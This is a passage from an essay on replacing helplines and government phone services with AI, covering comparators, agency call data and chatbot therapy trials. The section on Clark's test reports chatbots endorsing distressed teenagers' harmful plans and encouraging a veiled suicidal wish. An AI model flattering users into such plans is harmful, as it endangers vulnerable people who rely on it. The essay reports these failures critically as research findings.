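*Microbicides Development Programme* notes that other bodies were less strict. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, recommended that researchers offer the best treatment in the world where appropriate, and otherwise at least the best available in the country's public health system. Landes thought this brought back the double standard, but it is a useful middle position for public services. If a benefits agency's phone line has collapsed in one region, the agency can compare its AI with the regions where staff still answer. This is a demanding comparison, but the agency already pays for that level of service in those regions.

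The parallel is limited because researchers choose to enrol patients and owe them particular care, and the sponsors of the HIV trials could afford the drug. A small charity with no money may have nothing better to offer. *The Challenge of Discharging Research Ethics Duties in Resource-Constrained Settings* quotes international guidelines under which sponsors are not generally accountable for existing unjust conditions but must not make them worse. By that standard, a government that cut a service may not compare its AI with no service, though a charity that steps in to fill the gap may.

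### What happens to the other options

Under the third premise, the AI is an addition that people can ignore. But Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that trying the AI changes what people want next. In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The human listeners were other participants who had been told to be supportive.

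People who had asked for the AI rated it above the human listeners. People who had asked for a human but got the AI rated it about the same as the human listeners for empathy and enjoyment, but were somewhat more satisfied. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. Preferences also shifted towards AI among people who had originally wanted a human. In another study, run with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with ChatGPT for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

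These results do not show that people would give up a good helpline. The listeners were untrained strangers, and participants stated a preference on a questionnaire rather than making a decision in a crisis. Some may simply have learned that the AI was better than they expected. But the results affect how managers should read satisfaction surveys. If most users say after a closure that they are happy with the AI, that may be partly because it is what they have been using.

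A cheap substitute can also weaken the case for restoring staff. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that low-cost, always-available chatbots can shift responsibility for care onto individuals and technology platforms. A manager can use the number of unanswered calls as evidence when asking a funder for staff. Once an AI answers every call, that number falls to zero, even if most callers still have the problem they rang about.

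It would be wrong to leave people without help in order to keep unanswered calls as evidence of unmet need. The manager can instead count the people who still need a person after using the AI, and report that figure in place of the number of unanswered calls. Like a long queue, this figure doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for more staff.

### Ten thousand people

Suppose that 10,000 people contact a helpline in a year. Its staff reach 54% of them, help 20% of those they reach and harm 0.2%, for example by giving bad advice. An AI would reach everyone, help 8% and harm 1%. All these figures are illustrative. The table also includes a human-staffed line half the size, and a full-size line with an AI answering only the people its staff cannot reach.

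| Service | Reached | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human line, half size | 2,700 | 540 | about 5 |
| Human line | 5,400 | 1,080 | about 11 |
| AI alone | 10,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Human line, with AI for the rest | 10,000 | 1,448 | about 57 |

Compared with no service, the AI helps 800 people and harms 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are. Compared with the human line, the AI helps 280 fewer people and harms about 89 more, so it is worse however much weight one gives to harm. Compared with a human line half the size, it helps 260 more people and harms about 95 more, or fewer than three extra people helped for each extra person harmed. A manager can therefore largely determine the verdict by choosing the comparator.

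The last row shows where the better-than-nothing argument works. The staff cannot reach 4,600 people, so for them the alternative to the AI is nothing. The AI would help 368 of them and harm 46, assuming it does as well with them as with everyone else. For the 5,400 people the staff do reach, switching to the AI would cut the number helped from 1,080 to 432 and raise the number harmed from about 11 to 54. The argument can therefore justify adding the AI to the line, but not closing the line. Adding the AI costs more than replacing the line with it, because the organisation pays for both.

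Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. The 100 people harmed don't benefit from the help the AI gave 800 others. *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, Gilbert's discussion paper for the UK's Centre for Mental Health, reports that young people, isolated people and those facing long waits may be especially heavy users of AI mental health tools. It finds little detailed long-term evidence about who benefits most or who is most at risk. If the harm falls mainly on people in the worst condition, the service could be a bad one even if its average results are good.

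A bad answer can be worse than none because it stops people looking for help. Someone who can't get through to a benefits office may try again the next day, but someone wrongly told they don't qualify may give up. Gilbert cites a test by a cancer charity, the Eve Appeal, which put 25 scenarios to ChatGPT and found it did not identify ovarian cancer as a possible cause of persistent bloating. A woman who received that answer might put off seeing a doctor. Users may not notice such mistakes. None of the 20 people Purohit and Heuer interviewed mentioned false information, which could mean there was none or that they failed to recognise it.

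The zero in the top row of the table counts only harm that a service causes. Some people with no service will get worse or act on bad advice from elsewhere, so a fair comparison needs estimates of both kinds of harm.

Gilbert's own experience shows that the same tool can both help and harm. ChatGPT gave him useful information about withdrawal from an anti-anxiety medicine, but he came to rely on it for reassurance, and it encouraged his tendency to dwell on his symptoms. He sent an account of the conversations to his therapist, who told him to stop. Someone whose only service is the chatbot has no therapist to do this. Gilbert later went back to using ChatGPT in a more limited way.

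### Being heard by a person

Counting people as helped or harmed assumes that a person and a machine provide the same kind of thing. Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, denies this for most medical encounters. She argues that a good encounter includes recognition, in which the patient and the clinician each treat the other as a person whose reasons matter. Recognition must be voluntary and mutual, and it requires a capacity for consciousness. She holds that current chatbots meet none of these conditions, so a chatbot that asks after a patient's grandchildren only imitates recognition.

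Kreitmair considers what she calls the "objection from availability", which holds that health systems should embrace chatbots because there are too few clinicians and talking to a chatbot is better than a rushed appointment or none. She replies that staff shortages and falling profits do not oblige health systems to provide inadequate encounters. She argues that chatbots should supplement clinicians and never replace them entirely. She suggests there may be other ways to deal with the shortages, perhaps including other uses of AI, but says that solving them is beyond the scope of her article.

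Kreitmair's reply is strong against a hospital that has other options, because she rejects the premise that the shortage is fixed. It is much weaker for a patient who has no clinician to see, because an inadequate encounter is not necessarily worse than none. Kreitmair herself would allow chatbots that answer factual medical questions without pretending to care.

Many people like chatbots because a machine won't judge them. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chose the AI expected it to be far less judgmental than a person. Kreitmair replies that being accepted means something only if the other party could have disapproved. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), chaplains who had built chatbots said that people in distress need someone to carry their concerns with them, and that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a conversation.

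How much human contact matters depends on the service. Someone asking for a tax deadline just wants the date, and Kreitmair accepts that people need no recognition when they book an appointment. But many people who contacted NEDA's helpline wanted to talk to someone who had been through the same illness. If a comparison for that kind of service counts only correct information or lower symptom scores, it leaves out part of what the organisation has withdrawn.

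### How blame distorts the comparison

Decision makers also compare the AI with its alternatives by asking what they will be blamed for. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, define a counterfactual miss as a bad decision that would not have happened without the AI, and a counterfactual hit as a good one that would not have. Misses often lead to an investigation, but hits rarely do.

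Lehner and Yeo's main example, which uses invented numbers, is a clinic where AI helps a clinician read cancer scans. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The clinician alone finds 145 of the cancers. With the AI she finds 160, because it leads her to 25 that she would have overlooked but causes her to miss 10 that she would have caught. False alarms fall from 180 to 160. Lehner and Yeo add 2 points for each cancer found and 1 for each correct all-clear, and subtract 10 for each cancer missed and 1 for each false alarm. The average score per patient rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it.

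With credit and blame included, the value of using the AI is the sum over all outcomes of *p* × (*U* + *d* × *C*), where *p* is the probability of the outcome, *U* is its ordinary value, *d* is the chance that someone discovers the AI made the difference, and *C* is the extra credit or blame if they do. Reviewers trace 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI, and each one they trace subtracts 30 more points from the clinic's score. A cancer found only because of the AI adds 5 more points if someone discovers the AI's role, but this happens in just 1% of cases, since nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Per 1,000 patients, the eight discovered misses subtract 240 points, while credit for the 25 extra cancers found adds about one. After small adjustments for false alarms, the average falls to 0.152. The clinic therefore scores higher by rejecting the AI, even though the AI more than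 doubles the value of the clinic's results.

Lehner and Yeo see the same pattern in the withdrawal of Cruise's self-driving taxis from San Francisco in 2023. A study published by the company had found that its taxis were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than comparable human drivers. About a week later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian some 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California withdrew the company's licence, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, took the taxis off the road everywhere.

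People have little reason to be careful with a prediction program when they are unlikely to be blamed for its misses. Many US courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, despite serious concerns about its accuracy and fairness. When someone commits a serious crime after release, nobody can establish what the judge or parole board would have decided without the program, so its users face little blame.

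Managers who replace a public service with AI are likely to be too cautious about errors that make headlines and too relaxed about errors that go unnoticed. When a helpline chatbot gives dangerous advice, a user can post a screenshot, and managers may withdraw a tool that was helping people who had no other service. When a benefits chatbot wrongly discourages a claim, there may be no record of what a clerk would have said to compare its answer with.

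Lehner and Yeo suggest running a new system alongside the old one, so that people can see the mistakes of both. For a phone line, staff would answer a sample of the same questions as the AI. An organisation can do this only while it still has staff who know the answers.

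## Measuring human and automated service by the same standard

Before a human service shrinks, managers should record its reach, accuracy, waiting time, and resolution (the share of people whose problem it solves), then judge the AI by the same measures. In late 2025, auditors examined two large public phone services, Canada's tax lines and the US Social Security Administration's national number. Each agency had measured its staff and its machines differently.

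### Canada's tax lines before and after the cuts

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits, aims to have agents answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes. It met that standard in only one of the six years that the Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Agents | Calls answered within 15 minutes |
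|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3,517 | 43% |
| 2020–21 | 5,323 | 33% |
| 2021–22 | 7,186 | 54% |
| 2022–23 | 7,782 | 70% |
| 2023–24 | 5,837 | 49% |
| 2024–25 | 4,547 | 18% |

A chatbot would compare well with the service of 2024–25 but much less well with that of 2022–23. Staff numbers aren't the only cause of the decline in service. Calls rose by 30% in the last year alone, and the average answered call took about 16 minutes, up from about 10 in 2019–20.

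The conclusion also depends on how reach is measured. Agents answered 50% of all calls in 2023–24 and 32% the next year, while the number of calls that ended in the automated phone menu doubled to 14.2 million. If any response counts, reach barely changed, falling from 79% to 76%. In 8.6 million calls, the system sent people to the menu without offering them an agent.

Callers who reached an agent in 2024–25 waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as a year earlier. But an agency can shorten its average wait by turning people away. In 2017 the agency's standard was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and it met that standard by blocking many calls before they reached the queue.

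### What the test calls found

Between February and May 2025 the auditors made 167 calls to the agency and asked up to five general questions in each. Agents accurately answered 17% of the questions on individual tax, 56% of those on benefits and 54% of those on business tax. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, some about the caller's own account and some general.

| Accuracy of agents' answers | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
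|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, account questions | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but disputed how people interpreted them. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that only 50 of the 167 calls were general enquiries about individual tax, and that general enquiries make up about a fifth of the agency's calls. The agency is right that 17% does not describe the whole service. Weighted by type of call, accuracy on individual tax is about 78% if the test calls represent the general questions, or 84% if the recordings do. But the agency's chatbot cannot see anyone's account and can take over only the general questions, where the staff did worst.

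Nobody knows why agents did so much better in the recordings than in the test calls. The auditors chose the test questions, which may have been harder than the ones taxpayers usually ask. The recordings probably include only about ten general calls on individual tax, so the 50% figure is rough.

The agency already had its own reviewers, who assessed more than 130,000 recorded calls in 2024–25 and put accuracy at 94%. When the auditors rechecked a sample of 51 reviews, they largely agreed about accuracy but found many answers incomplete. The reviewers had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged half of them incomplete. One reviewer passed a call after checking a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. In July 2025 the agency cut reviews from eight to five per agent each month, citing its budget, which reduced its record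 of human performance while a chatbot was taking more of the questions.

### Six questions for a chatbot

The auditors put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, a scripted chatbot the agency launched in 2020. Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. Karen Hogan, the auditor general, said Charlie's score made it "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes, according to radio station CJME.

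Six questions are too few to support that comparison. Two right answers out of six are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 4% and 78%. The gap between Charlie and the other tools is stronger evidence, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if all the tools were equally accurate. The choice of questions also put Charlie at a disadvantage. Hogan told members of parliament that it held only general information on personal income tax and struggled with business questions, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

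The 50 calls on individual tax are better evidence. If they were a fair sample, the true accuracy would lie between roughly 9% and 30%, and even at the upper figure agents got most such questions wrong. The range could be wider, because an agent's answers within a call are likely to be right or wrong together. The Canada Revenue Agency called the 167 calls a small sample in its briefing for the *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Those 167 calls are too few to rank an agent against a chatbot, but enough to show a serious problem. A test of 400 questions would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three percentage points.

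### More staff and a new chatbot

In September 2025 the agency began a 100-day plan to improve service. It kept 850 agents whose contracts were about to end and arranged to rehire about 400 more. The share of callers it answered rose from 37% around the start of July to 70% in mid-September. The agency didn't expand its generative chatbot from 6,000 web pages to 18,000 until November, so staff probably account for most of the gain, though the time of year may have helped.

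By February 2026 the Canada Revenue Agency was serving more than 80% of callers and adding about 1,700 temporary agents for the tax season, according to its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026). The agency now counts each caller once, however often they call, and the figure doesn't include how long they waited, so the 80% isn't comparable with the 18% that the auditors reported. Complaints about the agency rose 27% in 2025–26, according to Niari's *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report* (2026), but that year includes months before the plan began.

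Much less is known about the generative chatbot's answers. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the chatbot was about 90% accurate in the agency's tests before release. The agency told parliament that it could not determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. But a random sample of a few hundred transcripts would give a good estimate, and the agency reviews more than 100,000 recordings of its human agents each year. Charlie and its successor had cost about $18 million and taken more than 18 million questions, or about a dollar per question, so the sample would add almost nothing to the total cost.

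The generative chatbot received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If it was right 90% of the time, it gave about 66,000 wrong answers.

Elsewhere in the Canadian government, officials have graded AI Answers, a trial chatbot that covers many departments, on real questions. In one trial, experts checked 800 of its answers and found 95% of those in English and 94% of those in French accurate, according to the Canadian Digital Service (2025). About 22% of the questions concerned the tax agency. Over three trials, experts graded the answers to 30% of 7,851 questions, and accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7%, according to the Government of Canada (2025). These results are encouraging, but many users wanted help signing in or finding a service,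 so the scores are not comparable with the phone agents' results on tax questions.

In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), AI experts called it risky for the tax agency to turn to AI while its staff struggled to give accurate information.

### US Social Security's phone line

Social Security's critics and managers have argued over its phone line since the agency cut staff in 2025. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the agency's Office of the Inspector General audited the line's figures for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Its report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), found that the published numbers were accurate and that service had improved. The line served callers on 68 million calls, 65% more than the year before. Another 25 million calls ended without service because the caller hung up or missed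 a callback, the agency did not call back, or the lines were full. Both totals count calls, so a person who called three times could be counted three times.

Automation accounts for the growth in calls served. A new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million. By these figures, staff served about 37 million calls in fiscal 2024 and 33 million in fiscal 2025. The comparison is approximate because the auditors did not check the 2024 data, and for part of 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call.

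The agency knows little about whether the automated calls solved callers' problems. It offers a survey to callers who speak to an employee, and 87% of those who answered in fiscal 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. It did not offer that survey to callers who dealt only with automation. They could leave feedback on the website, where comments about every kind of service are mixed together. The US tax service has a similar gap. Its inspector general found that the data it uses to measure its chatbots are unreliable, as Bramwell reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026).

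#### How long callers waited

Social Security's main measure of waiting is the "average speed of answer", which counts only time on hold and was 15 minutes for fiscal 2025. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call back, and a caller who accepts at once counts as having waited zero minutes. Staff handled 33 million calls, of which 23.8 million were callbacks with an average wait of 108.6 minutes. Including callback waits raises the average across all handled calls to about 93 minutes.

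Waiting at home for a call is much easier than listening to hold music, but the caller still has to be free to answer, so the burden is somewhere between zero and 93 minutes. The agency also cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day, and the caller must start again.

Even so, waits shortened. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average hold for people who stayed on the line fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. Callers abandoned about 911,000 calls in the queue in September, down from 1.6 million.

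Staffing changes make it hard to credit automation alone for the faster answers. The number of employees answering the line fell from about 4,670 in October 2024 to 4,050 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. By September the line had about 4,900 people, more than in October. Automation may still have helped a great deal. In May, before the extra staff arrived, the average was slightly shorter than in October, even though the line had only 4,100 employees and served more callers.

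Field-office employees do not serve visitors on the days they answer the national line. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in the offices, but the auditors did not examine the offices.

#### Claims and criticism in 2026

The Social Security Administration announced the audit in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The auditors had confirmed the agency's calculations and the improvement, using the agency's definition of waiting. In July 2025 the agency had removed callback wait times from its public website, along with most of its other phone measures.

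The Social Security Administration's later results are much better. The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, and automation handled 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). In July 2026 the average was 0.6 minutes, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). This could mean that staff answer nearly everyone immediately, or that many callers accept callbacks and their wait is counted as zero. The agency tracks how many callbacks it makes and how long people wait for them, so it could show which is true.

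The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. The agency compared the 5.6 minutes with 28 minutes in fiscal 2024, and the 0.6 minutes with 34 minutes that year. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, compared a wait of under five minutes in May 2026 with a monthly peak of 42 minutes, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*. The inspector general dates that peak to November 2023. By September 2024, before the cuts, the average had fallen to 12 minutes. The drop from 12 minutes to 5.6 is about half, well short of the 80% the agency reports.

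Two lawmakers disputed Bisignano's account at a June 2026 hearing, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. The critics' concern about staffing has a factual basis. The Social Security Administration told Senator Collins in a letter that its full-time permanent staff had fallen 15%, from 56,645 to 48,430, and its field-office staff 5%, to 22,652. The 1,000 employees who moved to the phones each day in 2025 equal about another 4% of field-office staff.

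The agency says field-office waits nevertheless fell by more than 30% between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. If that is right, borrowing staff did less damage than critics feared. But the agency warns in its letter that field-office phone figures can't be compared with those from earlier years because the phone system changed. An independent check of waits in the offices would be more convincing.

### Measures that would have settled the dispute

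Both agencies already collected much of the data they would need to do the following:

- Count people as well as calls, and publish the share who reached a person, the share who got only an automated answer and the share who got neither.
- Measure the wait from a person's first attempt until they get an answer, including callbacks and abandoned calls. Publish the median and the longest waits beside the average. Social Security had no median to give its auditors.
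- Put the same few hundred questions to staff and to the AI, and have specialists grade the answers for accuracy and completeness without knowing which came from whom.
- Ask every caller whether the service solved their problem, including those who dealt only with a machine, and count how many get in touch again about the same problem within a month.
- Record waits and backlogs in any office that lends staff to the phones, starting before the loan.
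- Begin at least a year before the first cuts, because demand is seasonal, and keep reporting the old measure for a year after introducing a new one.

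## Testing AI against no service

To find out whether AI is better than nothing, researchers can run a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use the AI or go without it and compares the two groups. They have run such trials on therapy chatbots, software that examines eyes or reads chest X-rays, and AI advice for clinicians. But the people who went without the AI usually had more help available than someone whose service has closed, and staff monitored the AI in most of the chatbot trials.

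### Therabot

Heinz and colleagues published the first randomised trial of Therabot, the expert-trained therapy chatbot, in 2025. They recruited 210 adults through a national Meta advertising campaign, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot and 104 stayed on a waiting list.

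The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the average score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. After eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Doctors count a fall of five points as clinically meaningful.

People on the waiting list therefore improved more than half as much as people who used the chatbot. A service that published only its users' before-and-after scores would have credited the chatbot with all 7.9 points. Similarly, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) follows 299 adults who used a mental health model for up to 12 months, which is useful for studying safety but cannot show how they would have done without the model.

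To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. They usually call a result of 0.8 or more large. Therabot's effect was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight at four weeks, and 0.79 and 0.63 at eight weeks. The trial was small, so the true effect on anxiety at four weeks could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3.

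Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, or about once for every four users. At that rate, a service with 10,000 users would need some 2,600 interventions. Its staff would also have to find the replies that needed correcting, and Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. Heinz and colleagues therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and a service that had dismissed its staff would not offer that supervision.

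The participants also differed from many people who lose a service. About 60% had a degree, about 27% were already receiving treatment, and all had volunteered to try an AI. They knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

### Why waiting lists inflate results

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials of therapy for depression, with 41,480 participants in total. The average effect was 0.95 in trials that compared therapy with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that compared it with usual care, meaning whatever treatment patients would ordinarily get. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the trials.

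Patients who received therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. The difference came mainly from the control groups, where people on waiting lists improved much less than people in usual care. Some may put off changing anything until their treatment starts. Waiting may also make people worse, as Therabot's critics argued. In a trial of an app for binge eating, people on the waiting list averaged 14 episodes at the start and 18 six weeks later, according to *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating*.

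Waiting lists are especially odd in a trial of an app, because an app can serve everyone at once. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps* uses a placebo app instead, partly because there was no plausible reason to give participants for making them wait.

All the therapies that Cuijpers and colleagues studied involved human support, so their figures apply to chatbots only by analogy. If comparison with a waiting list also accounts for a third of the measured effect in chatbot trials, Therabot's effect on anxiety would be about 0.56 instead of 0.84, which is still a worthwhile benefit.

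A person whose helpline has closed is in a different position from people in either a waitlist or a usual-care control group. Unlike people on a waitlist, they have not been promised treatment in a month, so they have no reason to wait. They may look for help elsewhere, as patients in usual care can, or give up. Where other services exist, a trial that compares the AI with usual care is probably better for estimating what the AI would add.

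### Trials against human therapists and other controls

More recent trials have used stronger comparisons. The table shows what stood behind each of the five systems and whom the researchers left out.

| System | Participants | Control groups | Length | Staff involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | 4 weeks, with follow-up at 8 | Staff read replies after sending |
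| Kai | Distressed students, excluding those with severe psychiatric disorders or already in therapy | Group therapy; waiting list | 12 weeks, with follow-up 3 months later | Clinicians reviewed risk alerts |
| AI feedback on an online course | Adults with social anxiety, excluding those at significant risk of suicide | Human feedback; no feedback; waiting list | 9 weeks | A psychologist read each message before sending |
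| ChatMind | Adults recruited online, excluding those in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT; no intervention | 3 weeks | None, but the app directed users in crisis to helplines |
| Wysa | Patients waiting for therapy, excluding those with suicidal thoughts or severe symptoms | Usual care | 12 weeks | Safety alerts, and therapy from the health service |

Kai's trial is the largest of the five. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomised 977 university students in Israel who had no access to formal mental health services (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*). Their *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports very similar results for 995 students, apparently from the same trial.

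After 12 weeks, the average anxiety score, on a scale from 0 to 21, had fallen from 7.2 to 6.3 among students using Kai. It had risen from 7.5 to 8.7 among students in group therapy and among those on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety, so this trial can't show how Kai compares with effective therapy. Kai was not clearly better than group therapy for depression, and neither treatment had a detectable effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

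Kai's advantage on anxiety lasted for another three months, although only 64% of the students completed that follow-up. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai had a human support team on call at all hours. The researchers say AI is no substitute for human treatment of complex conditions.

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish study that gave 220 people a nine-week online course based on a self-help manual. Some received weekly written feedback from a therapist, some received feedback drafted by a language model, and some received none. Another 43 people were put on a waiting list. With prior consent, the researchers misled some participants about who had written their feedback, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of expecting a human or a machine.

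The course worked very well. People who took it ended 13.6 points lower on a 0-to-68 scale than those who waited, an effect size of 1.23. People who received AI feedback scored 1.2 points worse than those who received human feedback, but the true difference could be anywhere from 5.9 points in favour of the human to 3.6 in favour of the AI. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a human advantage of more than 3.3 points, so the comparison was inconclusive. They had planned for 480 participants and recruited 263.

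Neither kind of feedback did better than the course alone. That result is also uncertain, because only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback completed the final questionnaire. But it suggests a service that loses its therapists could give people a good self-help course alone, which would be cheaper. The psychologist who checked the AI's messages changed none of them, though the trial excluded people for whom a bad message would have been most dangerous.

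In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with the therapy chatbot ChatMind, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or nothing. Depression scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the control group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT, and the two did not differ significantly. Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety. A larger share of participants finished the ChatGPT sessions (62%) than the ChatMind sessions (39%).

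Kuta and colleagues told the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, so that group had less to turn to than most people who lose a service. In this small trial, ChatMind added almost nothing beyond the free chatbot that such people could use instead.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing AI on a real queue, offering the Wysa app to people waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points with or without the app. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, randomised 76 and had results for 46, but needed 393 to detect a difference of two points. Patients in both groups also received about six therapy sessions during the trial. The result is too imprecise to show that Wysa is useless, but the recruitment figures do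 show how few patients on an ordinary waiting list end up in a trial.

Earlier digital tools also did poorly with people waiting for therapy. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found five randomised trials, only one of which showed a clear advantage over waiting or a self-help book. In that trial, trained psychologists wrote feedback to the patients. The eating-disorder chatbot ED ESSI later did better than information sheets, but its users also had an upcoming clinic appointment.

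Reviews of multiple chatbot trials find smaller benefits than the Therabot trial did. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* puts the average effect size at 0.40 for depression across ten trials and close to zero for anxiety across eight. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists an earlier analysis of 32 studies that found 0.29 for depression, but 13 of those studies had a high risk of bias. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* estimates 0.46 from 11 trials, but the trials varied so much that a new one might find a large benefit or some harm.

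Benefits may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. Kai's results are an exception, and researchers have not yet explained why.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

Four of the five trials in the table excluded people who were suicidal, severely ill or already in treatment. Such exclusions are normal and usually right, but crisis lines exist to serve these people. Most of what is known about how chatbots respond to them comes from tests with invented users.

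In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, companion apps and apps sold for therapy. Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed all six. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no human. Three supported a 14-year-old boy's wish to date his 24-year-old teacher.

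All ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But when the girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", three encouraged her, apparently without realising what she meant. A service that tests its chatbot only with plain statements such as "I want to kill myself" would miss this failure.

Clark's test was small. He chose the chatbots and judged the answers himself, and he did not compare them with human therapists' answers to the same teenagers. He also praised the chatbots for being supportive, which may have made them more agreeable, though real users praise them too. The results cannot show how often real teenagers get such answers, or whether those teenagers would have been safer with no chatbot.

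Trials are also too small to rule out rare but serious harms. If none of *n* people suffers a given harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among 104 chatbot users. That is consistent with a rate of up to 2.9%, or 290 people in a service with 10,000 users. The real rate is probably far lower, but a trial of that size can't show that.

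*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles and found that the most common safety concern was how chatbots handle crises and suicidal users. Some writers also feared that constantly available chatbots would be used to justify removing existing services. The trials do not support removing crisis lines, because none of them replaced one with an unsupervised chatbot.

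### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular checks. Many patients never go, because the check usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist.

An autonomous screening system photographs the retina in an ordinary clinic and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the first such system at ten US clinics on 900 adults who had diabetes but had not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. Specialists at an independent centre also judged each patient's eyes from more detailed images.

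The system detected 87.2% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would find 174, miss 26 and send 74 healthy people to a specialist. The US regulator authorised the system in 2018.

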